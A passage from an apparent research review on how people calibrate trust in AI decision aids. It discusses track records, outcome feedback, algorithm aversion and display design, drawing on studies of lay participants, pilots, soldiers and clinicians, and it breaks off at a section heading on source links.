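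Operators who are close to guessing can learn almost nothing about a model's accuracy from how often it agrees with them. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants were right on only 53.6% of the first 20 cases before seeing the model's predictions. If their errors were unrelated to the model's, a model that was right 55% of the time would have agreed with them on about 50% of cases, and one that was right 95% of the time on about 53%. A better model would agree less often with people who were wrong on most cases.

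Focusing on confident judgments is a sensible improvement if operators are more accurate when they are more confident. In cases where the operator is right 90% of the time, the AI that is 80% accurate would agree with them 74% of the time, and the AI that is 60% accurate would agree 58% of the time. But those are likely to be the easier cases, and the AI's accuracy may be different on the difficult ones where the operator needs advice.

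Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses may repeat the doctors' errors. It would often agree with them, and they would have no sign of trouble in the cases where both they and the model were wrong.

### Learning from outcomes

Outcome feedback, which shows people whether each decision was right, gives them much better evidence. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn et al., 2024) compared it with displays of how a model reached its predictions. Feedback had a larger and more reliable effect on trust, but both had only modest effects on how well people performed the task.

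#### A chart of past performance

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) tested a chart of past accuracy in a diabetes task. Their 108 participants, none with medical expertise in diabetes, chose from each of 20 pairs of meals the one that would better keep blood sugar stable. They answered each question alone, then after seeing the AI's choice, and then again with one of six kinds of additional support. For one group of 18, that support was the chart, which compared their accuracy on past questions with the AI's.

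The published counts for all six groups imply that the AI was right on about 78% of questions, while participants were right on about 65% before seeing its choice and only about 68% after. Participants showed no ability to tell right advice from wrong. When they had first chosen the other meal, they switched to the AI's choice 42% of the time if it was right and 46% if it was wrong.

The chart did not fix this. Participants became slightly worse at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, though the change was not significant. The improvement in accuracy was borderline (p = 0.092), but the abstract presents it as significant. One participant wrote that the chart gave them "a visual 'faith' in the AI", which sounds more like reassurance than a way to find errors.

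The group had only 18 people, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect. The article's text and tables also swap some trust ratings between this group and one that answered AI-generated questions, so it is unclear which group's trust fell significantly. Still, a chart of past scores, like any overall record, contains no information about the meals on the screen.

#### Choosing from a pool of systems

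The delegation experiment by Erlei and colleagues, described earlier for its data-quality labels, also tested how well people learn from outcomes. After each decision, participants found out whether the answer was right. The ten systems on offer changed each time, so participants could not track any one system's record. They could still learn how good the pool was overall, because the share of bad systems stayed the same.

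The share was 30%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Half of the participants in the table saw an accuracy score for each system. Every system with a low score was bad, but a third of the bad systems had high scores. The second and third columns follow from the design, in which good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

| Bad systems in the pool | Accuracy of a random choice | Accuracy of a random choice among high scores | Decisions delegated, with and without scores combined | Delegations to bad systems, no scores | Delegations to bad systems, with scores |
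|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67.5% | 80.6% | 60% | 32.1% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 45.0% | 65.0% | 48% | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 33.8% | 33% | 92.2% | 84.5% |

Participants who saw outcomes but no scores delegated less when more of the systems were bad, but they adjusted far too little. In the worst pool, they still delegated about a third of their decisions, although most of the systems were less accurate than random guessing. They underestimated the share of bad systems in that pool and overestimated it in the best one, and their estimates barely improved with experience.

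The accuracy scores helped people choose better systems. They got about 1.2 more answers right out of every ten in the best pool and 0.8 more in the middle one. The gain in the worst pool was not significant. But the scores had no detectable effect on how often people delegated, even though they should have in the middle pool. Erlei and colleagues assumed from earlier research that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. On that assumption, people in the middle pool should have kept all their decisions if they saw no scores and delegated them all to highly rated systems if they did.

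Knowing which system is best therefore seems to be a separate problem from knowing when to use it. Most operators have only one system, so their problem is knowing when to use it, and the scores did not help with that.

### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms human forecasters. If this were a general rule, showing people an honest track record could drive them away from good advice, because any realistic record includes errors.

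In the speed-dating experiment, by contrast, participants followed the model more after learning that it had been wrong on a fifth of the cases. Yin and colleagues also cite Logg and colleagues, who found that people gave more weight to predictions about songs and romantic matches when they believed the predictions came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. This preference was weaker when the alternative was their own judgment.

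Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Yin and colleagues' participants saw only a total, so they never learned which couples the model had been wrong about. An aid that misses a clearly visible soldier in a photograph makes a memorable mistake. Yu and colleagues, also cited by Yin's team, found that a system's failures affected trust more than its successes did. A summary may weaken this effect by presenting failures together with successes.

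This cannot be the whole explanation. The students who chose their own answers for the coupons had also received a summary, and it favored the aid. But they had to use either their own answers or the aid's for all ten slides, whereas the speed-dating participants could accept or reject each prediction. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. A wish to keep control may also explain why people with full information delegated too little in the delegation experiment.

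No experiment here varied all these conditions separately, so this explanation is tentative. If control is the main reason, aversion should be less of a problem when operators can override the advice case by case. For example, a doctor who can disagree with a particular alert has less reason to reject the whole system.

People can also react too little to failures. The 2001 army report describes research by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated orange-juice plant and could operate each part manually or automatically. They rarely changed their choice during a session, even after a failure.

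### Design choices

#### Overall and subgroup figures

An overall accuracy figure can be almost meaningless when the condition being predicted is rare. If 33 of every 1,000 hospital stays involve sepsis, software that never produces an alert is right about 97% of the time. The speed-dating experiments avoided this problem because both answers were reasonably common. A hospital would need to show separately the share of sepsis cases the software catches and the share of its alerts that are right.

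Yin and colleagues describe a survey by Kay and colleagues in which people judging hypothetical applications tended to give more weight to the share of real events a system caught than to the share of its detections that were correct. The weighting differed between applications, so a display designed for one task may omit the figure that matters most in another.

Accuracy figures for subgroups are more likely than overall figures to help operators tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. In the income experiment, showing accuracy for similar people changed which predictions participants followed, while the overall figure did not. However, that figure came from stored data, and none of these experiments compared an overall running record with one divided into subgroups.

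He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies could help people understand an AI's stated accuracy. But this better understanding did not necessarily lead people to rely on the AI more appropriately or make better decisions with it.

#### Early errors

When a track record starts empty, luck strongly influences users' first impressions. If an AI is right 80% of the time, about a quarter of new users will see it make at least two mistakes in its first five pieces of advice, while a third will see none. These two groups could start with opposite opinions of the same system.

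Those opinions may not even out quickly. Rechkemmer and Yin cite a study in which a system lost trust by making wrong decisions and did not fully regain it after making an equal number of right ones. They also cite research in which investors relied heavily on the most recent information about a stock. Early failures and recent ones can therefore both have too much influence, depending on the situation.

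A hospital could reduce the problem by running the AI on 100 local cases before showing anyone its advice. If it were right on 80 of them, two mistakes in the next five cases would lower the displayed accuracy only from 80% to 79%. A doctor might still remember the mistakes, but would see them alongside the AI's record on all 105 cases.

#### Recent or lifetime results

An accuracy figure based on a long record is stable but slow to reflect a change. If an AI has been right on 800 of 1,000 cases and its accuracy then drops to 65%, its lifetime accuracy will still be 78.6% after another 100 cases, while its accuracy over the last 100 will be about 65%.

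Short records produce false alarms. An AI with a steady accuracy of 80% will score 70% or less on a run of 20 cases about a fifth of the time, so someone who sees only the last 20 cases might suspect a decline that has not happened.

Showing the long and short records together, with the number of cases in each, seems a reasonable compromise. People would still have to recognize when a difference is too small to matter. Yin and colleagues recommend displaying the uncertainty of small samples, but they did not test whether this reduces overreaction.

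#### Delayed and missing outcomes

The experiments could provide a complete record because the researchers already knew the right answers. At work, some answers are known only later. If an AI advises on ten cases a day and outcomes take 30 days, the record is always about 300 cases behind, and a sudden fault would not appear in it for a month.

Some outcomes may also take longer to observe than others. A borrower can default within months but may take years to repay in full. If a lender counts a case only when it is finished, the first results will include too large a share of defaults, and an AI that recommends loans will look worse than it is.

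Other outcomes are never observed. Suppose an AI recommends approving 600 of 1,000 loan applications and is right about 90% of them, but is right about only 60% of the 400 it recommends rejecting. Its overall accuracy is 78%. If the lender follows all the advice, it will learn only whether the approved applicants repay, so the AI's track record will show 90% accuracy.

The track record of sepsis software has a similar gap if staff investigate only the patients it flags. They can count false alerts but may never discover some of the cases the software missed, so a record built from those investigations would not show the risk of omission errors. The hospital would also have to check a sample of unflagged patients to find missed cases.

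#### Software updates

The speed-dating experiments are also a good test of an outdated track record, although Yin and colleagues did not design them for that. In their third experiment, the model got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases right, depending on the group. For the last 20 cases, everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of which were right. Participants got no further feedback, so they could not know that the old record no longer applied.

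People who had seen a poor record still followed the model less than people who had seen a good one, although the advice was now identical. The same happened in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, where the old record had the largest effect on behavior. On the last 20 cases, participants' own answers were right only 63% of the time before they saw the model's advice, which was right 80% of the time. Those who followed the model less because of its poor record therefore probably missed an easy way to improve their accuracy.

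An unannounced software update could mislead operators in this way, in either direction. Even an announced update can cause trouble if people have learned where the old version was reliable. Rechkemmer and Yin cite research in which trust depended partly on whether an updated model was compatible with people's experience of the previous version.

The safest approach is to keep a separate record for each version, but this leaves operators with almost no evidence just after an update, when they most need it. Developers could provide some evidence by running the new version on past cases with known outcomes. They would have to exclude any cases used to train it, since a model usually does better on those.

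## Studies with pilots, soldiers and clinicians

Most participants in the experiments described so far had no training in the task and little to lose by getting it wrong. Professionals know more and answer for their decisions, so they might make better use of the same displays. The few relevant studies suggest that expertise helps people sense when advice is wrong but does not reliably stop them from following it. A display helped most clearly in a flight simulator, where pilots who could see an aid's confidence rise and fall stalled less often than pilots who knew only its average reliability.

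### Pilots flying in ice

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a planned system that would use neural networks to infer from the aircraft's behavior how ice was affecting it. Of 386 regional airline pilots who answered the team's survey, 93% relied mainly on looking for ice, but pilots cannot always see the tail. Confusing wing icing with tail icing is dangerous because the standard recovery from a wing stall can make a tail stall worse.

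The team first tested what happened when such an aid gave wrong information. They had 27 commercial pilots fly 20 approaches each in a moving simulator, 16 of them with ice. Some pilots had no aid, some had a status display that showed where the ice was, and others had a command display that recommended a response. The information was right 70% of the time. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

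These figures imply that pilots did worse with the aid than without it. If the aid were accurate in 70% of encounters and inaccurate in the rest, the overall stall rate would be about 39%. If the stall rates with accurate and inaccurate information stayed the same, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time for pilots to do as well as they did without it. But if pilots knew when the aid was wrong, and used their own judgment only in those cases, the same aid would cut the stall rate to about 22%.

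Sarter and Schroeder (2001), who reported the experiment in more detail, found that wrong information was most harmful on the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A pilot who reads that the ice is on the wing can compare this with how the aircraft is handling, whereas a pilot following a command skips that step. In unfamiliar conditions, pilots have less experience to compare the information with. Sarter and Schroeder suggested status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable, although Bragg and colleagues thought commands might be better when pilots have to act at once.

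#### Overall reliability or current confidence

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether a better display could help pilots judge when to follow a decision aid for icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half had a display of its current confidence and how that had changed over time.

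The pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. When their first response to the ice wasn't working, they were also more likely to reverse it.

The reversals suggest that the display helped pilots decide, after a first response failed, whether to persist or to conclude that the aid had misidentified the problem. An overall reliability figure, such as 70%, is the same whether or not the aid is right this time. Low or falling displayed confidence gives the pilot a reason to suspect the aid, and the pilot can check that suspicion against how the aircraft is flying.

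This is better evidence than most of the lay experiments provide, because a stall is a bad result regardless of how much the pilot trusted the aid. It also fits the earlier argument that a constant figure cannot identify which advice is wrong. A low current confidence level works much like a statement of the aid's limitations in that particular case.

The findings from McGuirl and Sarter's 30 pilots may not apply widely. The pilots always had another response to try, and a confidence display would do less for an operator with no second option. The benefit also depends on confidence usually falling when the aid is wrong. In the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues, a misleadingly high confidence score made lay participants more likely to follow wrong advice. Because all of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had some information about reliability, the comparison also cannot show whether the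 overall figure helped.

### Soldiers telling friend from enemy

Soldiers may have only seconds to decide whether a distant figure is an enemy. Engineers have developed combat-identification aids to reduce the risk of soldiers shooting their own side. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), written for the Canadian defence research agency, describes a system in which a unit on the rifle sends a laser signal and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply identifies the target as a friend, but if there is no reply, the target could be an enemy, a neutral person or a friend whose transponder is not working.

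How often transponders fail therefore affects how a soldier should treat silence. Suppose there are 50 friends and 50 enemies in an area. If 90% of the friends' transponders work, 55 people will not reply, and five of them, or one in 11, will be friends. If only 60% work, 70 will not reply, and 20 of them, or two in seven, will be friends. A soldier who knows this should be slower to fire in the second situation. But the soldier can't tell from the failure rate which of the silent people are friends, and still has to look at uniforms, weapons and behavior.

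Wang, Jamieson and Hollands measured these two abilities separately. They calculated sensitivity and response bias from how often participants engaged enemies and how often they engaged friends. Sensitivity is how well participants' decisions separated enemies from friends, and response bias is how ready they were to shoot in general. The best response bias depends on the share of enemies and on the rewards and penalties for each outcome, so the researchers could work out whether someone was relying on the aid too much or too little.

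In the first experiment, published by Wang and colleagues in 2009, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. When the researchers told them the true figure, they trusted and relied on the aid more appropriately. Stated accuracy helped less in most of the lay experiments. It may have been more useful here because participants learned what one particular signal meant, rather than how accurate the system was in general.

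People who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more, but the direct link between belief and reliance was not strong. In a second experiment, changing how the aid switched on and how it presented its answer affected trust but generally not reliance.

#### The format of the reliability display

Neyedli and colleagues (2011) compared ways of showing reliability on the aid's own display. One was a graphic that dimmed and degraded as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a proportion. They also varied whether reliability appeared with the target's identity or separately.

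Participants had greater sensitivity with the degrading graphic, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined reliability and identity. Someone who has to look in two places may act on the identity before noticing the warning. The result supports the earlier suggestion that the age of a blood test should appear beside a sepsis score rather than on another page.

Bryant's report does not describe the participants in these experiments as soldiers, so the experiments are weak evidence about trained users. In a different experiment from the same project, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each person they met was hostile. When their instructions had mentioned a general threat, they reported more hostile people and misidentified slightly more friends and neutrals as enemies. Expecting a threat in the field could undo some of the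 benefit of knowing an aid's true reliability.

In the most realistic of these studies, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers fired live ammunition while wearing goggles that limited their vision. Their rifles were fitted with an identification system that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Both reliability and visibility had significant effects. The study shows that reliability matters to soldiers under pressure, but it doesn't show how to tell them about it.

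Designers may not have a reliability figure to display. Jamieson explained in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* that people will not share the reliability of military aids with researchers because it is sensitive. The researchers instead try to establish how reliable an aid would need to be to help soldiers, a threshold like the 83% break-even point in the icing example.

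### Clinicians judging AI advice

Physicians at a Japanese university hospital were good at recognizing when an AI's list of diagnoses contained the right one but poor at noticing when it did not. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 physicians 20 written cases drawn from real patients. Each case came with ten possible diagnoses from software that had questioned the patient on a tablet. The list included the right diagnosis in half the cases. The physicians had three minutes per case to suggest up to three diagnoses of their own.

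The experiment's only intervention was to have ten of the physicians also say whether the right diagnosis was on the AI's list. They answered yes in 87 of the 100 judgments where the diagnosis was on the list and in 64 of the 100 where it was not.

Asking the question did not help. Physicians who had to answer it made the right diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The list's accuracy was 50%, but those who answered the question estimated it at 72.5%, while the other group estimated 45%. The difference between the estimates was not significant either, but it does not suggest that the question improved calibration.

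Physicians who judged the list correctly then made the right diagnosis 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% for those who judged it wrongly. Better-calibrated trust may have led to better diagnoses, but the cause may also run the other way, because a doctor who has already recognized appendicitis can easily see whether it is on the list.

The question, like a general disclaimer, prompted physicians to doubt the AI but gave them no information about when to do so. Sakamoto and colleagues explain its failure similarly, contrasting it with an earlier drone experiment in which the system warned people when they trusted it too much.

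#### Feedback after every case

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave clinicians much more to learn from. They recruited 68 participants from a paid online panel, of whom 59 said they were registered nurses and nine said they were physicians. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Ten of the recommendations were right. For each case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and rated it from 1 to 7 on trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether the recommendation was right and gained or lost ten points.

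Participants accepted about 84% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, so they could partly tell them apart. Their decisions were right 66% of the time, compared with 52% if they had rejected every recommendation. Still, they accepted about two-thirds of the advice from a system that was wrong 52% of the time.

The AI's advice was right in the first four cases and wrong in the fifth. In one of the two series of cases, the average trust rating fell from 5.4 on the fourth case to 3.6 on the fifth, before participants learned that the advice was wrong. Many had evidently noticed a problem, but across both series, 28 of the 68 participants still accepted the recommendation.

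By the sixth case, every participant knew that the AI made mistakes. Yet they accepted 51% of the remaining wrong recommendations, compared with a 41% acceptance rate for the first one. Later cases may have been harder to judge, but these results give no sign that outcome feedback made people better at catching errors. The study can't show whether feedback helped, because every participant received it. Just over half of the AI's advice was also wrong, making it much less reliable than anything a hospital should use.

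Specialists may behave differently. Choudhury and colleagues compare their results with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied more on right advice than on wrong advice but relied little on the AI overall. The dermatologists classified images in their own specialty, while Choudhury's participants, mostly from nursing, judged general diagnoses and treatments. This makes it hard to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task.

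### How often researchers measure calibration

Few studies of clinicians and AI measure whether clinicians trust the AI at the right times. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies from January 2015 to October 2025. Only 57 explicitly measured trust. Of those, 41 used self-reports, 17 observed behavior, and six used a calibration metric, such as how often trust was appropriate. Some studies used more than one method.

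Eleven of the 57 studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Only six of the 57 used a calibration metric, so at least five of these 11 reached that conclusion without one. Some reported higher diagnostic accuracy, which does not by itself show that trust matched competence.

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) examined what makes AI advice more or less useful to clinicians. They found 45 studies published by May 2025 that had at least 30 participants. Only two took place in real clinical settings, and only one tracked how decisions changed over time. One study shared the AI's performance metrics with clinicians, which raised their trust, but none gave users performance feedback as they worked.

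The studies closest to testing the three features mostly concern explanations and confidence. Two compared global explanations, which describe a model's structure and overall performance, with explanations of an individual patient's result. In one study, the patient-specific explanations improved performance. In the other, they increased agreement with the AI, which is not clear evidence of a benefit.

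In another study, clinicians saw how certain the AI was. Their diagnoses improved overall but got worse when the AI was highly certain. Jackson and colleagues think this decline may reflect automation bias.

### What expertise changes

Experts can check advice against their own knowledge, and two studies in the Jackson review found that they were less likely to follow wrong advice. However, experts were also harder to persuade in general. They trusted the AI less or found it less helpful in four of five studies, and agreed with it less often in five of ten. The other five found no clear relationship between expertise and agreement.

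This caution leads experts to reject some of the AI's good advice along with its mistakes, which may be why the overall results are so mixed. AI assistance improved performance by similar amounts for experts and nonexperts in nine studies, more for nonexperts in six and more for experts in two. The benefit depends on how good the person already is compared with the AI, as in the earlier example of the operator who is right 70% of the time.

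Jackson and colleagues suggest that clinicians' trust may be naturally appropriate at the group level, because those with the least to gain from AI advice also trust it least. But individual clinicians often could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Expertise seems to help clinicians set their overall level of trust more than it helps them spot wrong recommendations. If so, an overall accuracy figure would mostly repeat an adjustment that experts already make, and a warning about the particular case would help them more.

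Experts may also be better able to act on such a warning. In one of the reviewed studies, explanations helped experts but not nonexperts when the AI was uncertain. In an exploratory analysis, Choudhury and colleagues found that the gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations was about 0.7 points wider among participants with more than ten years of experience. This is encouraging, but it concerns trust ratings, not decisions. The gap was narrower on cases participants found difficult, where they most needed to notice a mistake.

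Clinicians who were less confident in their first opinion were also more likely to switch when the AI's answer differed. This is sensible if their confidence reflects their accuracy, but it offers no protection when an unusual patient makes the clinician unsure and the AI wrong.

#### Time pressure and workload

Operators with little time cannot check much. In one study that Jackson and colleagues describe, a time limit made clinicians' diagnoses worse when they worked alone. With AI support, clinicians under the same limit did as well as those without a limit, because they relied on the AI. This reliance helps when the advice is good, but it would make bad advice more dangerous.

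Choudhury and colleagues gave half of their participants 45 seconds per case and the other half no limit. The two groups accepted almost the same share of wrong recommendations, 50.5% and 49.5%. This is weak evidence about the effect of time pressure, because the groups also saw different cases and the group with the limit was more experienced. In that group, 74% had worked for more than ten years, compared with 38% in the other. Participants ran out of time without answering in 50 instances, which the researchers counted as rejections.

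A new display can also add to the workload it is meant to reduce. Bragg and colleagues were concerned that another visual signal would overload pilots, so they used vibrations to communicate the onset, location and severity of icing. A simulator study with 24 pilots had promising results. Operators with no attention to spare for a warning light will not read a model card either.

Designers can save operators time by having the AI tell them what to do. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians agreed with the AI more when it gave instructions than when it neutrally described the situation. Instructions are risky when they are wrong, as the pilots' command display shows.

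#### Accountability

Professionals have to answer for their decisions, and experiments rarely reproduce this. In Choudhury's study, the penalty for a mistake was ten points. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 27 discussed accountability, and 13 took the position that the clinician remains responsible. But researchers seldom tested how that responsibility affects what clinicians do. It could make them check the AI more carefully, or follow it because ignoring a correct warning would be hard to justify.

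Operators at work can also respond to an AI in more ways than most experiments allow. In research by Sivaraman and colleagues, cited by Choudhury and colleagues, intensive-care clinicians often accepted part of an AI's treatment advice, rejected another part or delayed acting on it.

There is some evidence that clinicians treating real patients favor their own judgment. Jackson and colleagues cite two deployments in which clinicians rejected AI recommendations that conflicted with their first opinion, and patient outcomes did not change. In the vignette studies, by contrast, clinicians relied too much on the AI. If under-reliance is common on the wards, a display that only warns clinicians about the AI's weaknesses could make it worse, and they may have more need of evidence that helps them recognize when the AI is right and they are wrong.

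## What operators say they want, and how they use prototypes

Interviews, surveys and usability tests can show which facts clinicians would use, when they want to see them and which wording they misread, but they can't establish that a display improves decisions. Experimenters usually choose a display's facts, timing and wording before the experiment starts.

Clinicians repeatedly asked where a system is strong and where it is weak. They could not get a usable answer from accuracy figures alone. Little evidence supports some of the features they liked best.

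### What pathologists asked for

For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the model's known strengths and limitations, its medical point of view and what its developers had designed it to do best. They compared this with what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion.

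The comparison suggests how a general fact about an AI could help an operator judge a particular output. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to grade cancers too severely can discount that colleague's severe grades and take the mild ones more seriously. Knowing the same about an AI would give the pathologist a reason to trust its mild grades more than its severe ones, which an overall accuracy figure cannot provide.

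The team then tried to answer the pathologists' questions in training materials for a prostate cancer assistant. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) report in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* that standard performance measures were not enough, because pathologists did not know their own accuracy on each type of case and so could not tell when the model was likely to do better.

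The developers compared the model with general pathologists and found it much better at separating grade group 1, the mildest, from grade group 2. Even this comparison helped only after they turned it into advice that pathologists who were unsure between the two groups should consider the model's answer carefully if it chose group 1, to avoid grading the cancer too high.

Twenty pathologists received the materials, then graded biopsies with and without the AI over eight weeks. Nine of the 17 who later answered questions about the materials mentioned this advice. The table shows how accurately the two groups graded.

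| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the advice (9) | 71% | 78% |
| Did not mention it (8) | 69% | 72% |

The AI raised accuracy by seven points among those who mentioned the advice and three among those who didn't. The groups did about equally well without the AI, so general skill probably doesn't explain the difference. But the team made this comparison after the study, and the pathologists the AI helped most may have been more likely to remember the advice. Everyone also received the materials, so the study had no comparison group without them.

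This is suggestive evidence that a well-worded statement of a system's strengths can help experts. The statement also addresses under-reliance, because it identifies a situation where the AI is likely to be right and the pathologist wrong.

Some requests were expensive to meet, because developers can describe a model's weak area only if someone has labelled the cases in it. Pathologists wanted to know how the model performed on difficult material such as crushed tissue. The data recorded only the cancer grade, so the developers could not say. They initially decided against paying experts to add more labels, and later paid for them mainly to improve the model.

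Information about where the data came from had a more general effect. Several pathologists valued knowing that specialists in urological cancers had supplied the reference grades, and one said they might otherwise have ignored the model. This knowledge may be a good reason to trust the model more overall, but it applies equally to every biopsy.

### How radiologists fit AI into their reading

For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. All the radiologists had used such software for four years. The interviewers did not show participants a common example, so they may have had quite different systems in mind.

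Radiologists and AI experts both wanted to know why the software had flagged a finding, how certain it was and where it was likely to fail. Radiologists mostly asked for a heatmap of the suspicious area and a confidence level for each finding. They also wanted to see the software's sensitivity, specificity and known limitations. The AI experts put more emphasis on describing the training data.

Several radiologists described reading the film, forming a preliminary diagnosis, consulting the AI and then looking at the film again. Many radiologists therefore wanted the AI's marks hidden until they asked for them. This protects their independent judgment, but they may not always look at the film again afterwards. One radiologist said that if the AI flagged the same area that had concerned her, "then we're done", although she and the AI could both have missed something else.

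The radiologists had learned from experience that the software could make certain mistakes, such as reading nipple shadows or electrocardiogram leads as disease, and they wanted a quick way to report them. Radiologists can learn about such weaknesses through daily use only when the errors are visible on the screen.

#### Numbers and missing inputs

Confidence levels were popular but easy to misread. One AI expert warned that a high confidence score does not guarantee that the heatmap marks the right place. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong also cite a usability test in which radiologists did not know how to interpret confidence values and asked which levels were clinically meaningful. In that test, AI assistance added 14 seconds to each report, a 33% increase, though the increase could have been due to chance. The Thai radiologists read 31 films a day on average, so the same delay would add about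 seven minutes to their day.

Another problem was information the AI did not have. Diagnosing tuberculosis usually requires the patient's history, and one radiologist warned that software without that context could be misleading. Cai and colleagues found a way to document such gaps. When they asked an engineer to describe a model's inputs, the engineer said "images and metadata". They then asked which inputs a doctor would normally consider but the model did not receive, and the engineer named the progression of the disease over time, which a doctor could then check.

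### What acute-care clinicians said about trust

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. Only 22 had used AI in their clinical work. In the survey, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

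Darla and colleagues suggest that the gap between these figures means clinicians' trust depends on transparency. The two questions do not establish that, because someone who considers AI unreliable can still agree that understanding it would help. Understanding AI should also lower trust when it reveals a fault.

All 57 respondents rated transparency as important or very important, but they did not have to say how much time they would give up for it. When they rated what mattered for introducing a system, avoiding disruption to their work came first, and 91% rated it highly.

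Interviews with 11 of the clinicians give a better idea of what they would want to see. An emergency physician complained that recorded vital signs contained a lot of "garbage", and a nurse said knowing who had entered the original information would increase trust. Both comments support showing the inputs behind an output and where each input came from.

#### Preferences between mock alerts

The interviewees also compared pairs of mock alerts recommending a change of intravenous fluid. Ten of the 11 preferred to accept or reject the change themselves rather than have it made automatically unless they cancelled it. Seven preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the research, and two wanted a short message with a link. One nurse said she would open the studies when she had time, which may well be after the decision.

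Eight of the 11 interviewees preferred an alert that did not mention AI, although all 11 had stressed the importance of explainability. Some were tired of the term or thought that seeing it everywhere would reduce trust. Leaving it out would remove the most basic information about the recommendation's source, that an algorithm produced it. Darla and colleagues acknowledge this ethical problem and do not recommend the change without further study.

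These preferences are weak evidence about any single design choice, because each pair of alerts differed in several ways and everyone saw them in the same order. Darla and colleagues also describe a "preference-effectiveness paradox", in which the designs clinicians prefer may not work best in practice. Optional alerts leave clinicians in control, but busy staff may miss them or give them low priority.

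### Checking a summary against the record

Provenance suits summaries of patient records because the evidence for each statement should already be in the record. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested a prototype in which clicking any sentence of a summary opens the original note beside the summary, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it.

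The software keeps track of which note each summary sentence came from, but it has to find the supporting sentence afterwards. It converts sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and picks the closest match in the note. It labels a match "verified" if the similarity score is at least 0.70. The team chose this cutoff through clinical review and did not formally validate it.

Very similar sentences can contradict each other, as "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" do, so a reader who saw only the "verified" category could be badly misled. Opening the note is safer because the reader can see the contradiction. The prototype also highlights only one sentence, even when the summary combines several.

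#### What the participants did

The participants were 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians. They thought aloud while using the prototype with two invented patient records, in Zoom sessions of about 30 minutes. One record covered an emergency visit for an ankle injury, and the other several years of outpatient care.

Participants could check as many sentences as they liked, but Parambath and colleagues do not report how often people opened the source. They say that clinicians focused on statements that were clinically important, unexpected or likely to influence a decision.

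This is a sensible way to use limited time, but readers may not click on a false statement that looks ordinary, and they can't click on a fact the summary leaves out. Readers of medical-note summaries in *Traceable Text* (2024) sometimes had the second problem when they wanted to understand a passage that the summary did not cover. Source links also have uses besides checking. Six of those readers used them to look up details, while two used them largely to check accuracy.

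Participants gave the click-to-inspect prototype an average of 86.25 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. One said that seeing the exact line in the note made it much easier to trust the summary. Parambath and colleagues concluded that the design may reduce the work of checking and support calibrated trust.

The ease-of-use result is convincing enough, but there is no evidence that the prototype calibrates trust. Parambath and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how fast or accurately people checked statements, or whether they caught false ones. Adding a few false statements to the two summaries would have been at least a first test. All three also own shares in the company that developed the prototype.

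#### Source links in a working tool

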